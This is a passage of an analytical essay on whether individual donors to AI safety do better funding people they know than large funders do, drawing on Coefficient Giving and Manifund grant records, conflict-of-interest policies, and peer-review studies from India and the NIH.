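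The foundation has since moved some way towards Alexander's position and now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more. It says it has recommended at least $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Long grants also save the staff some rechecking. These grants shrink the funding gaps at famous organisations, but individuals with local knowledge were always likely to find better opportunities elsewhere.

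### Small grants in the foundation's records

The foundation has also made small grants. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a $5,000 grant, made under the foundation's old name, to update a survey of research agendas in the field. Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*, a copy of the foundation's entry, dates it to November 2024. Longterm Wiki (2026) also lists a $42,000 grant in April 2022 for a group led by Jaime Sevilla that studied trends in machine learning.

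The foundation's capacity-building team, which funds training, events and people entering the field, makes most of the small grants. A member of that team has said that it makes many grants under $100,000, far more than the foundation's other teams do. They conceded that the application form was slightly long for a very small project, but thought an applicant could finish it in much less than two days. The average grant is much larger, at about $300,000 according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice for the university's researchers.

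The foundation already knew Arb Research when it gave it the $5,000. Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — Staff Support* shows that the foundation had given Arb $25,000 in February 2023 to hire more people, and Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — AI Governance Retreat* shows another $70,000 in April 2025. The $5,000 was also for a new edition of a survey, and the foundation could read the first edition, which Arb had produced in 2023. A review might therefore take an hour. If that hour is valued at $1,500 to $5,000, the project would still have to be worth 1.3 to 2 times the bar, which is quite possible for a survey that a whole field uses. The grant proves that the foundation will give as little as $5,000, but it is weak evidence that the foundation would consider a $5,000 request from a stranger.

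### Written floors and practical ones

None of the foundation's main programmes for AI safety sets an absolute minimum grant size, but some state a usual one. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, which closed to new applicants in 2025, said that grants would typically run from $50,000 to $5 million and that small ones would need only the written proposal and a short video call.

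The governance programme came closest to setting a minimum grant size in writing. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance stated a preference for starting new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year, and said that smaller projects "should ideally be funded by other funders in the space". Applicants could still ask for less if other funders had turned them down. This is an odd rule for a donor who hopes to find what the foundation overlooked. It sends small governance projects to other funders first, so those that reached Coefficient Giving had usually been turned down elsewhere.

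The programmes that remain open are better suited to small requests. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* offers anything from small grants for individuals to multi-year support for organisations, and Coefficient Giving aims to decide most cases within three months. Its *Career development and transition funding* pays individuals to study, take unpaid internships or explore a change of career. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget and a CV, and the foundation aims to decide within six weeks. Robi Rahman, for example, used his grant for four months of part-time study and internships while moving from chemical engineering to AI safety. In May 2026 the foundation began sharing the evaluation of these applications for some weeks with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in AI safety, but it still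 makes the final decisions.

A funder can exclude small projects in practice without setting a minimum grant size. Closing the governance programme probably did more to exclude them than the $200,000 guideline had, because people could still ask for an exception to the guideline. The capacity-building programme does not fill this gap, because it is not primarily meant for direct work such as technical research. A researcher who wants $15,000 for a specific experiment and is not changing careers fits neither open programme well.

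Recent research awards show the same pattern. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years for a university team, which is modest by Coefficient Giving's current standards. The foundation's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is almost 400 times as big.

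### The donor's hour and the foundation's

An individual assessing a stranger's application had no advantage over a fund whose staff time cost $85 an hour, but compares better with Coefficient Giving. Suppose a donor needs 15 hours to assess a $5,000 request that a professional could judge in five. At $85 an hour, the donor's time costs $1,275. The foundation's five hours cost $7,500 to $25,000 if delay destroys 10 percent of the money's value, or $750 to $2,500 if it destroys 1 percent. The donor's assessment is much cheaper in the first case and at least competitive in the second, though the donor has no advantage in judgement and may still pick worse projects.

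These costs also weaken Shulman's objection that a donor who finds something good could tell a foundation about it. Even if a trusted recommendation cuts the review from five hours to one, the foundation still spends time worth $1,500 to $5,000 on a $5,000 grant. The donor can save the foundation that time by funding the project directly. For a project that needs $300,000, the donor should recommend it to the foundation, because an hour of review costs little relative to the grant.

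Career changes are an exception, which complicates the argument from local knowledge. Coefficient Giving's programme for them covers some of what Todd suggested as personal gifts, and it may turn down promising applicants who have secured equivalent support elsewhere. A donor who pays for a friend's master's degree may therefore replace a grant the foundation would have made. The friend should usually apply first, since the form is short, and the donor can pay if the foundation declines or if the friend needs the money in less than six weeks.

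## A $7,200 grant to someone the donor knew

Telling a friend to apply first only works if the friend is willing to apply. In October 2023 Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor with about $50,000 to give, granted $7,200 to the philosopher Robert Long. By Becker's account, Long would not have asked for the money unprompted. The two had been housemates for a couple of months that year. Becker published his reasons at the time and reviewed all his grants that December, so this grant to an acquaintance is unusually well documented.

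Long studies whether AI systems could be conscious and whether they might be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Earlier in 2023 he told Becker about experiments he wanted to run that needed access to the most advanced models. He would have needed a desk at an AI company and permission to use its models, but almost none of its engineers' time. He had good contacts at the leading companies but decided not to ask them because he was busy, the request might annoy people, and a similar one had been more or less declined a couple of months before. Becker found this "preposterous" for one of the world's top experts on the subject, and thought Long should be considering whether to start a research group.

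The grant could pay for Long's time but not for access to models. In his Manifund proposal, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long planned to spend five weeks writing a research strategy and doing more empirical work. Becker worked out how Long would otherwise spend those weeks. Long was writing one paper with the AI safety researcher Ethan Perez and another with the philosopher Jeff Sebo, answering press and podcast requests about a recent report, and looking for jobs and funding. Becker wanted him to do more of the empirical work with Perez, and accepted the paper with Sebo because Long had already committed to it. He thought the publicity could wait a year and the job search was a waste of Long's time.

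Publicity and job hunting together took a little under half of Long's week, which Becker put at 20 hours. He rounded the resulting 100 hours up to 120, to cover expenses and a possible underestimate, and paid $60 for each:

120 × $60 = $7,200.

He left the funding target at $12,000, enough for all 200 working hours in the five weeks, and other donors gave $4,820.

Becker also listed his doubts. He didn't think Long needed the money "in some sense", but believed that people should be paid for important work and wanted to encourage future applicants. He thought he could change only part of what Long did. He was also far out of his depth in the subject, so he relied on Long not to make foolish decisions. His doubt that Long needed the money looks justified, since about three years later $2,020 of it was still in Long's Manifund account.

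### What followed

Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch". He had done more of the work Becker wanted and finished the paper with Perez on whether an AI system's reports about itself could be evidence of its moral status. That paper grew into a small research programme, which includes a 2024 paper on whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection. Long's report on the grant does not mention the strategy document.

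Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that about a year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. Eleos has raised more than $2 million from funders including Longview and Macroscopic. It also carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Manifund describes as the first that a developer had officially commissioned for a frontier model. Eleos was still small in November 2025, with a staff of three according to Rodriguez, who interviewed Long for a podcast.

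Manifund published this account while raising money and picked the grant as one of its successes. The paper with Perez was already under way, so the grant probably brought it forward by weeks. Long was already an established expert and might well have founded Eleos without those 120 hours.

However, even a small effect would have made the grant worthwhile. If Eleos's $2 million does twice as much good as it would at the funding bar, Eleos's existence adds as much good as another $2 million spent at the bar. A $7,200 grant then pays for itself if it raises the chance of Eleos existing by 0.36 percentage points. An effect of that size is easy to believe but impossible to check, and someone could make the same argument for almost any small gift to a person who later did well. Long's account of how he spent the five weeks is better evidence, though it supports a smaller claim.

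### What a friend can know

Becker knew three things about Long that people often lump together as local knowledge: that an opportunity existed, how good Long was, and that Long would not apply without being asked.

Becker knew of the opportunity because he had been in the conversation. Long had experiments ready and was spending nearly half his time on other things. No funder could have learned this from Long's publications, but someone who knew it could pass it on in one email.

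Any funder could have found evidence of Long's ability within an hour. He had a doctorate from New York University under David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind, had led a research group on digital minds at the Future of Humanity Institute, and had just released a substantial report. Becker may have learned something about Long's reliability by living with him, but the case for the grant didn't depend on it. A colleague's view would matter far more for someone without a degree or publications.

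Becker also saw that Long was reluctant to ask. Long was already applying for funding of some kind, since Becker wanted partly to spare him that, but he had not asked for money to do this work now. A fund that waits for applications can't use that kind of knowledge, because someone has to approach the person first. A friend can do that without giving money, and Becker had been nudging Long towards empirical work since earlier in the year. Long's plans changed once Becker offered money as well, which suggests that the money achieved something advice had not, although Long had also finished his big report in the meantime.

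### How much of Becker's giving used local knowledge

Becker initially thought his advantage would be his unusually large professional network. By December he thought he had been "pretty wrong" about this. Of his eight grants, only Long's came from private knowledge he would have had without being a regrantor. Only one other, to a policy group run by Greg Sadler, came from asking his network for recommendations, and the person who recommended Sadler had funded him before.

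The eight grants came to $51,000, and most of them filled gaps of another kind.

| Reason others might have missed it | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The person would not have asked without Becker | Long, Zhonghao He, Alexa Pan | $10,450 |
| Philanthropic money is hard to use for the work | Holly Elmore, Jordan Schneider | $20,050 |
| Open Philanthropy had, more or less, passed on it | Sadler's group, Nuño Sempere's ALERT | $18,000 |
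| No particular reason given | Marcel van Diemen | $2,500 |

Becker offered several guesses about why his network produced so little. He thought opportunities come up in face-to-face conversation, and he had been isolated in 2023. His contacts weren't used to looking out for projects. And $50,000 was too little to act on the best kind of tip, that a particular person should start a particular organisation. This last problem is worse for an ordinary donor with $5,000.

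Becker's later grants fit this explanation. He went to work at METR and became a regrantor again in 2025, with a larger budget. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, in April 2026 he gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had influenced his view of it extremely heavily. Daily contact with people in the field seems to have helped his grantmaking more than a long list of acquaintances had.

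He was happier with his decisions about what not to fund. He avoided grants that depended on comparing research agendas, because he had no deep expertise in any of them. He also passed over ideas so obvious that others would fund them if they were any good, such as career changes by mathematics olympiad medallists. Some projects excited him but seemed easier for someone else to judge, and more expert grantmakers later funded all of them. An individual donor can easily follow the same policy.

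Becker was the first donor to nearly all the projects he funded, and most later received significant money from others. He took this as a sign of good judgement. The later funding shows that other funders shared his taste, but some of them had read his reasoning and deferred to it, so it is not fully independent evidence of his judgement. He also expected a regrantor's returns to fall quickly, because the first few grants use up the best opportunities the regrantor knows about. This is a reason for individuals to give one or two such gifts and send the rest of their money elsewhere.

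### A model of two readers

A small model shows how much a colleague's knowledge could be worth, and how easily friendship could spoil it. Value is in multiples of the funding bar. Before anyone looks at a project, its expected value is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, so if values follow a normal distribution about three projects in ten are truly above the bar. A reader then sees a signal *s*, which is the project's true value plus random noise with standard deviation *σ*. The best estimate of the true value is

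0.5 + (*s* − 0.5) / (1 + *σ*²).

The noisier the signal, the closer the reader's estimate should stay to 0.5. Suppose a funder and a colleague both see a signal of 3, but the funder's quick reading has noise of 2 and the colleague's knowledge has noise of 0.5. If both reason correctly from what they know, the colleague's estimate is 0.5 + 2.5/1.25 = 2.5. The funder's is 0.5 + 2.5/5 = 1.0, exactly at the bar, so the funder has no reason to prefer this project to the last grant on its list.

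Suppose the colleague is also a friend, and the friendship has raised the signal from 2 to 3. The colleague still estimates 2.5, but the right figure is 0.5 + 1.5/1.25 = 1.7, which still makes the gift a good one. If the friendship has instead raised the signal from 1 to 2, the colleague estimates 1.7, but the right figure is 0.9, slightly below the bar. Careful reasoning doesn't help, because the error is already in the signal. More contact may not help either, since it can reduce the noise while strengthening the friendship.

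The damage is clearer over many projects. Each reader in the table funds every project they estimate to be above 1. The last column shows the average gain per project seen, compared with spending the same money at the bar. The gain is given as a multiple of one grant.

| Reader | Share funded | Average value of funded projects | Gain per project seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder, quick reading | 13% | 1.22 | 0.03 |
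| Colleague | 29% | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| Colleague whose friendship always adds 1 | 63% | 1.03 | 0.02 |

A colleague gains over five times as much per project as the funder. But if friendship adds 1 to every signal, nearly all of that gain disappears, and the colleague does slightly worse than a stranger skimming applications. A friend who knew the size of the error could correct for it by funding only projects that seem worth at least 1.8. But few people know how much they overrate their friends, and they don't overrate all of them equally.

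Funders also see many more projects than individual donors do. Quickly reading 100 applications gains about as much in total as knowing 18 people as well as a colleague does, and few donors know 18 potential grantees that well.

These numbers are illustrative. It would take field studies to find out whether insiders' judgement is so much less noisy and how far loyalty distorts it. The model also fits Long imperfectly, since a funder reading his record would have had a noise level far below 2.

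### Recommending or giving

Shulman's objection that the colleague could simply tell a funder is still unanswered. If the funder believes the colleague's report, its estimate also rises to 2.5. Even a sceptical funder who assigns the recommendation noise of 1 arrives at 1.75, well above the bar. The colleague can then keep the money for something else.

Funders listen to recommendations, as Habryka did in 2019. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), he added that a referrer the managers had never met could earn their trust through a public record of good judgement. But he discounted Tyler Cowen's endorsement because he didn't know how freely Cowen gave endorsements. A donor with no such record who recommends a former housemate should expect a larger discount.

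Giving directly is better than recommending a grant when the funder cannot verify what the donor knows. Habryka has pointed to projects that shape a community's culture, which people on the spot can judge but a committee largely can't. For example, a local group might need $500 to hire a room for an event. Someone who attends the group knows who organises it and whether earlier events were any good, but explaining this to a fund could take more time than a $500 grant justifies. Some outside checks are still possible, such as whether members will buy tickets.

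Another reason to give directly is that funds can be slow. Over a period that ended in April 2023, the LTFF's median response time was 29 days, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, and its all-time average was 54 days. Becker's grant covered 35 days, so a typical wait would have lasted almost as long as the project, and Long would have kept answering journalists and applying for jobs in the meantime. One regrantor on Manifund had decided on grants in under a week, and Manifund could then wire the money within three days. One recipient told Becker that other funders had paid nine months after they said they would.

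The remaining reason is the cost of checking. The LTFF's overhead is about $2,000 per grant, so a $7,200 project is worth processing if it is worth at least 1.28 times the bar, and cost was not an obstacle there. At Coefficient Giving, an hour of a grantmaker's time is worth $1,500 to $5,000. One hour of checking is therefore justified only if the project is worth at least 1.2 to 1.7 times the bar, and five hours only if it is worth at least 2 to 4.5 times. A project that the colleague correctly values at 2.5 times the bar would justify one hour of checking but perhaps not five. A recommendation may be enough if the foundation's staff trust the donor enough to check for only an hour, but otherwise the donor should fund the project directly.

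Given Long's record, a recommendation to the LTFF would probably have worked, but it would have been slower. He would also have had to write another application, which was the sort of work Becker was paying him to stop doing. Giving him the money directly had a modest advantage, mainly in speed and convenience.

A donor can also pay for the first weeks and recommend the person to a fund for the rest. Becker sometimes made small grants partly to show other funders that he was seriously interested. A recommendation is more credible when the donor has spent $2,000 of their own money on the project, although a friend might spend that much out of loyalty.

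The choice also depends on what funders are looking for. In 2023 few sought out work on AI consciousness, but Longview Philanthropy's *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) invited proposals for projects, research fellowships and career development in the field. Someone in Long's position now has an obvious place to apply, and a friend may help most by sending them the link before the deadline.

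### Favouritism

A donor who funds friends on the grounds of knowing them well may just be favoring friends. But the relationships most likely to bias a grantmaker are also the ones that inform them, as Linch, a part-time LTFF manager, pointed out in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*. If the committee member closest to an applicant always withdraws, the rest decide with less knowledge and spend more time catching up. Linch at first withdrew over even small conflicts of interest, but later settled on a sliding scale, with withdrawal certain for romantic partners, very likely for housemates and people who share an employer, and probable for close friends. Other ties called only for disclosure.

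Grantmakers have set different rules for funding people they know. The Long Term Future Fund's *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy, proposed that a manager withdraw over a romantic relationship that was current or had ended within a year. For a close living arrangement, the manager would only have to disclose it publicly if the grant went ahead. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *COI policies for grantmakers* suggests that housemates and friends disclose the relationship, and adds that a conflicted person could share what they know without voting. EA Funds later made withdrawal the default for people who live together, but allowed an exception when nobody else could judge the work. Its example was a safety researcher whose housemate was the only person who knew the research area.

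Some readers wanted stricter rules. One commenter on the LTFF's draft could not imagine voting objectively on a grant to a room-mate or close friend, especially one in desperate need of money. Another, replying to Linch, argued that it is better not to fund an existential-risk project if its approval depends on the vote of the applicant's close friend. The commenter's reason was that it's often hard to tell whether a project in this field will help or do harm, so a small bias can decide the answer.

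That rule is too broad, because it would forbid harmless gifts along with risky ones. It would also prevent most of what local knowledge is supposed to achieve, because well-informed individuals hope to find projects that only a friend would fund.

The commenter's argument is strong for projects that could do serious damage, such as a public campaign or research with dangerous applications, but weak for five weeks of a philosopher's time, where the worst outcome is probably that the money achieves nothing. A donor could reasonably follow the strict rule for risky projects and a looser one for the rest.

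Some of these safeguards don't work for an individual donor, who can't withdraw and leave the decision to colleagues, but disclosure does. Manifund asks regrantors on its form about romantic, professional, financial, family and housemate ties, and Becker answered that he had lived with Long and learned of the grant that way. A donor who gives privately can tell a knowledgeable third person about the friendship and ask for an opinion before paying, or write down what they expect the friend to achieve and check a few months later.

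Publicity may matter more than any formal rule. Becker found that regranting made him examine his decisions much harder than he had examined his earlier donations. He attributed a little of this to the larger sums, but most of it to feeling responsible for whether projects happened, choosing among projects without an established reputation, and not wanting to look foolish in front of his peers. A donor who gives privately to a friend has no audience, which removes a good part of the pressure to examine the decision carefully.

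Money can also change the friendship. Linch warned against a culture of patronage, in which people trade favours for grants, and thought grantees should not feel grateful to the person who approved their money. It is hard not to feel grateful to a friend who has just paid your rent. Becker had worried that people would treat him differently once he had money to give, but noticed only a little of this.

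### People without contacts

Even a donor who judges friends perfectly will miss promising people who have no well-off friends. Long, by contrast, had contacts at the top AI companies and was short of time more than money.

Open applications reduce this problem but don't remove it. In a sample of about 200 LTFF applications, 50 to 60 percent of applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, including its forum, local groups and personal connections. Fewer than 5 percent had found it through an online search. Referrals also helped some applicants during review.

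Gifts between friends do the most harm if they replace money that would have gone to a fund open to strangers. They do less harm if the donor would otherwise have given to a large organisation that the foundations already support. A donor worried about this can use local knowledge to find people who wouldn't think of applying and urge them to apply, rather than to pay them. Becker's $1,750 and $1,500 grants to He and Pan began with that kind of encouragement, and neither relied on private knowledge Becker would have had anyway.

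## Whether insiders judge people better

No AI safety funder appears to have tested whether insiders judge people better than outsiders do, or how much loyalty distorts insiders' judgement. Economists have measured both effects among small businesses in India and biomedical scientists in the United States.

### Neighbours who rated one another

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, studied 1,345 owners of very small businesses on the edge of Amravati, a city of about 550,000 people in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Many were tailors, grocers, hairdressers or food sellers. None had permanent paid employees, and they earned about $2.50 a day on average. The researchers grouped them with near neighbours, about five to a group, who reported visiting one another 22 times in the previous month.

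Behind a privacy screen, each owner rated the others on a five-point scale for how much a $100 grant would raise their profits. The researchers then gave $100 to a third of the owners, chosen by lottery. Because the choice was random, they could compare winners and losers whom the neighbours had rated equally and attribute the difference in their later earnings to the grant.

On average, the grant raised a household's monthly income by 9.5 percent of the grant's value (9.4 percent in the version Hussam and colleagues published in 2022). Owners whom neighbours had rated in the top third earned a monthly return of between 24 and 30 percent, while those in the bottom third had no detectable gain. The researchers estimated that giving the money to the highest-rated owners would have roughly tripled the total return.

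The neighbours also knew things that a detailed survey missed. J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, a summary from a network that runs randomised trials on poverty, compares the neighbours' ratings with predictions from observable traits such as age, education and household size.

| Who would get the grant | Monthly return |
|---|---|
| Owners picked at random | 9.4% |
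| Top third by observable traits alone | 13.6% |
| Top third by neighbours' ratings | 24–30% |
| Top third by traits and ratings together | 38% |

Top-rated winners also worked about 10 hours a week more than top-rated losers, and counting their own labour as a cost lowers their return to about 23 percent a month. So the neighbours were partly predicting who would respond to the money by working harder, which is close to what a donor wants to know about a researcher. Adding owners' ratings of themselves to their neighbours' ratings did not clearly improve the predictions.

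These estimates are imprecise. In one version of the analysis, reported in the *Online Appendix for Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2021), the grant's effect on monthly income was 28 percentage points higher for the top third than for the bottom third, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 49 points. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reanalysed the data and found a minor coding error that affected one of the main tables but not the conclusions. The results also held when they treated outliers differently and divided the owners into quarters instead of thirds. These checks are reassuring about the analysis, but they use data from the same experiment, and nobody knows whether neighbours in another city would do as well.

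### Honesty when money was at stake

The owners gave these ratings before they heard that their answers might affect who got money. To test their honesty, the researchers later asked about income, profits and assets, and told half the owners that whoever the group ranked highest would get extra lottery tickets. The correlation between the rankings and the truth was 30 to 34 percent lower in this half. People favoured themselves, their families and their close friends.

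The experiment therefore didn't measure the return on grants influenced by neighbours with a stake in who received them. If their ratings of growth potential lost accuracy in the same proportion, the top third would earn about 19 to 23 percent a month, still about twice the average.

Paying people for truthful answers largely solved the problem. The researchers used a rule called the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will answer, then scores both against other people's reports, so nobody needs to know the true answer. The researchers told the owners only that honest reporting would earn them about 100 rupees extra on average, two-thirds of a day's wage. With money at stake, these payments more than doubled accuracy, according to J-PAL. The researchers' own summary, VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through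 community surveys in India* (2019), reports that the payments virtually eliminated the temptation to lie for favourites. *Paying for the Truth*, a similar experiment with farmers, also found that people lied for family and friends when nobody paid them for accuracy, and that payment improved their reports.

In the model in the Long case, friends sincerely overrate each other. If the Amravati owners had sincerely overrated each other, a small payment for honesty should have had little effect. Its large effect suggests that they mostly knew the truth and misreported it. But payment also improved accuracy when nothing was at stake, so some people may just have tried harder.

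If favouritism is mostly lying about friends' ability, it is a smaller problem for individual donors than for regrantors. The owners were steering a research team's money towards their friends at no cost to themselves. Individual donors give their own money, so they have nobody to deceive, and they bear the loss if they overrate a friend. A regrantor, or a donor recommending a friend to a foundation, is in much the same position as the owners.

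Publicity improved accuracy less than payment did. When money was at stake, letting the group see everyone's rankings had little effect. This counts somewhat against Joel Becker's impression that an audience made him a more careful grantmaker. But Becker's audience was his professional peers, while the owners answered in front of the people they were ranking.

### Reviewers who favoured their own field

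AI safety research looks more like biomedical science than like a grocery. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) studied almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of working scientists score the applications, and the NIH funds them almost entirely in order of score. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

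Related applicants may be better scientists, so comparing them with everyone else would prove little. The committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who are similarly qualified but have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of reviewers had cited, but different numbers of permanent members. If the mix of permanent and temporary members among those reviewers is unrelated to the quality of the applications, any difference in success comes from the permanent members' greater influence.

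Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists often apply to the NIH with research that is nearly finished, and publish it even if they are turned down. She matched the titles of applications to papers that the same scientists published too soon afterwards for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the papers' citations.

Expertise and bias then leave different traces. A reviewer who knows the field well should help strong applications and hurt weak ones, whereas a biased reviewer helps (or hurts) all of them. In simplified form, let *Q* be an application's quality compared with the average, and *R* the number of related permanent reviewers:

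chance of funding = *a* + *bR* + *cQ* + *d*(*R* × *Q*).

The term *b* represents bias, which raises every related application's chances by the same amount, and *d* represents expertise, which makes success depend more closely on quality when related reviewers are present.

Li found both bias and expertise. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality would. But her measure of how well the committees recognised good work was over 50 percent higher for applicants with at least one related permanent member. On balance, the benefits of expertise outweighed the costs of bias. If the committees had treated these applicants as unrelated, the quality of NIH-supported research, measured by citations and publications, would have fallen by 2 to 3 percent. In the published version,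 *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

Li's estimates leave out a slower harm. Love reports in *When the Experts Are Biased* that Li thinks scientists who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. In an article from the American Economic Association, Li adds that a clubby field can discourage students from entering it. The same could happen in AI safety if newcomers believed that donors fund their friends.

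### How much bias a recommendation can survive

Li's paper also has a model relevant to whether a donor should recommend a friend to a funder or fund the friend directly. In the model, a reviewer knows a project's quality better than the committee does, but gets a private benefit *B* if the committee funds it. The reviewer therefore recommends any project that seems better than the committee's bar minus *B*. The committee knows this and follows the advice only if the recommended projects are good enough on average.

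Suppose that projects are worth anything from 0 to 1.6 with equal probability, the bar is 1, and the reviewer sees each project's value exactly. With a bias of 0.3, the reviewer recommends everything above 0.7. Those projects are worth 1.15 on average, so the committee should follow the advice. With a bias of 0.6, the reviewer recommends everything above 0.4, and the average falls to 1. If the bias is any larger, the committee should ignore the reviewer's recommendations, even for projects that are excellent.

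A well-informed friend can thus be quite biased and still give useful advice. But in the model, a donor with a bias above 0.6 who funds friends directly instead of recommending them will back projects worth less than 1 on average. That donor would do better giving to an organisation that a foundation already supports.

### Evidence that insiders are harsh or imprecise

Some evidence points to the opposite bias. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues call this "intellectual distance" and argue that it systematically affects evaluations. The NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were, while reviewers in the blinded experiment did not. Expertise may make people more critical, while knowing whose proposal it is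 may make them more generous. If so, a donor who is both an expert and a friend of the applicant is prone to two opposite errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Experts may also be unable to make fine distinctions. Lab Manager's *Researchers peer review system for awarding NIH grants is flawed* describes an analysis of the top 20 percent of NIH grants, in which reviewers' rankings barely predicted which projects would be cited most. The reviewers could tell this top group from applications in the bottom half. Prediction always looks worse over a narrow range, but the finding still suggests that insiders are better at spotting weak work than at finding the best. That is enough for a donor only if the funding bar falls outside the range of projects that experts struggle to rank.

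All of this is based on few experiments. In a review of randomised studies of peer evaluation, revised in January 2026, Boudreau describes causal research on the subject as limited.

### From shopkeepers to AI safety researchers

The Amravati neighbours predicted profit, which the researchers could measure within a year. An AI safety donor tries to predict whether research will reduce a risk, and may never find out whether it did. Li used citations as a substitute measure, but a paper can be widely cited without making any AI system safer. Knowledge of the person, such as how hard they work, should carry over best to AI safety. Close colleagues can easily share a mistaken view of which research matters, and knowing each other better won't correct it.

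The two studies also compare insiders' judgment with very different alternatives. In Amravati the alternative was a lottery or a household survey, and the neighbours' ratings added a great deal. At the NIH everyone on the committee was already a scientist, and the special knowledge of related reviewers improved the results by only 2 to 3 percent. Grantmakers in AI safety know the field and often the applicants, so they resemble the NIH committee more than the lottery, and the tripling in Amravati is not a good estimate of a donor's advantage over them. An insider who acted alone might still beat them by more than 2 to 3 percent, since Li's figure is for changing how a committee with dozens of other members treats some applicants.

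A donor is also one judge, whereas the Amravati results average the ratings of about four. Hussam and colleagues found no sign of diminishing returns from adding ratings, up to four, and their figures suggest that a single rating has almost no predictive value. An extra point in four neighbours' average rating predicted 673 rupees of additional monthly profit from the grant, compared with only 91 rupees for an extra point from one neighbour.

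Most of this gap is an artefact of the regression, which compares each household with its own past. With one survey before the grants and three after, disagreement between the people rating a household counts four times as heavily as differences between households. If *w* is the variance of that disagreement and *b* the variance between households' average ratings, the figure for a single rating should be

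673 / (1 + 4*w*/*b*).

A result of 91 implies that *w*/*b* is about 1.6. The same ratio predicts 214 rupees for averages of two ratings and 393 for averages of three, matching the online appendix exactly. Without the distortion, one neighbour's rating is about 60 percent as strongly correlated with the return as the average of four. If we also account for the loss of accuracy when money was at stake, a single neighbour with a stake in the outcome might pick people who earn 15 to 18 percent a month, compared with 9.4 percent for people chosen at random.

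Averaging also helps because four people rarely all have the same friends, so a donor has a reason to seek two or three separate outside opinions instead of one.

The lottery is the hardest part of the Amravati experiment to reproduce. AI safety grants go to people someone rated highly, so when a grantee does well, nobody can tell what an equally rated person would have done without the money. A funder could choose by lot among applicants near its bar and compare them later, but it would need a great many applicants. The Amravati experiment had 1,345 participants and an outcome measured in rupees, and the researchers considered it only just large enough. The LTFF made far fewer grants than that in total.

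## Paying for an independent researcher's time

There has been no lottery like the one in Amravati for grants to researchers, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Independent researchers in AI safety work without an employer or university post, and usually live on grants that last a few months. Joseph Bloom, whom Manifund counts among its early successes, had been working this way for six months in July 2023 when Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, gave him $25,000. Manifund says the money let him continue for another six months. Bloom later released a software library called SAE Lens and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope. He now leads the work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

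Bloom's field is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. His main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the activity inside a language model into thousands of "features". People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as words that start with M. SAE Lens helps researchers train and study sparse autoencoders, and Gemma Scope is a public set of them for Google's Gemma models. Researchers can browse and test the features on Neuronpedia, a website that Manifund also funded early.

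### Who paid for Bloom's time

Dylan Mavrides, an individual donor, supplied nearly half of the money. He gave $25,000 of his own money, which brought the project to its minimum target, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. Six smaller gifts took the total on Bloom's Manifund account to $51,400.

The LTFF had supported Bloom first. *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants since January 2022, lists $50,000 for six months of his research starting in February 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The LTFF therefore probably paid for most of the time he had already spent working independently. At that rate, $25,000 covers three months, so funding six months took both large gifts.

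Mavrides was unusually well placed to beat the baseline, because experienced grantmakers thought Bloom worth funding and there was a real chance that they couldn't afford him. An LTFF manager had already examined Bloom's first results and heard from a referee who ranked him among the top three participants on a training course. Abramovitch had committed part of his regranting budget. But the fund that might have renewed Bloom's grant had just under $1 million in reserve on 3 July, about a month's spending, and had put the lowest-rated 40 percent of the grants above its bar on hold. Mavrides therefore didn't need private knowledge of Bloom to make a good gift, though he may have had some.

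In his progress report on Manifund, Bloom describes spending three months with a colleague on a model that moves around a simple grid, then studying how a language model stores the spelling of words. He thought the work had gone slowly and might be redundant, and he wouldn't claim that it had advanced the field much. Some researchers suggested that he change direction, and he asked Abramovitch and Mavrides whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders. They agreed. By the time of the report, he had spent about two months on sparse autoencoders, supervised by the researcher Neel Nanda at MATS, and had built his own library for training them.

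So the most useful results came from a plan that neither donor had originally funded. They had picked a capable person and let him change course. Their money may only have brought the results forward, since Lightspeed, another grant programme, had by then given Bloom enough for six more months. But he had no obvious job to go to, and DeepMind had turned him down after an interview.

### $2,500 for a website

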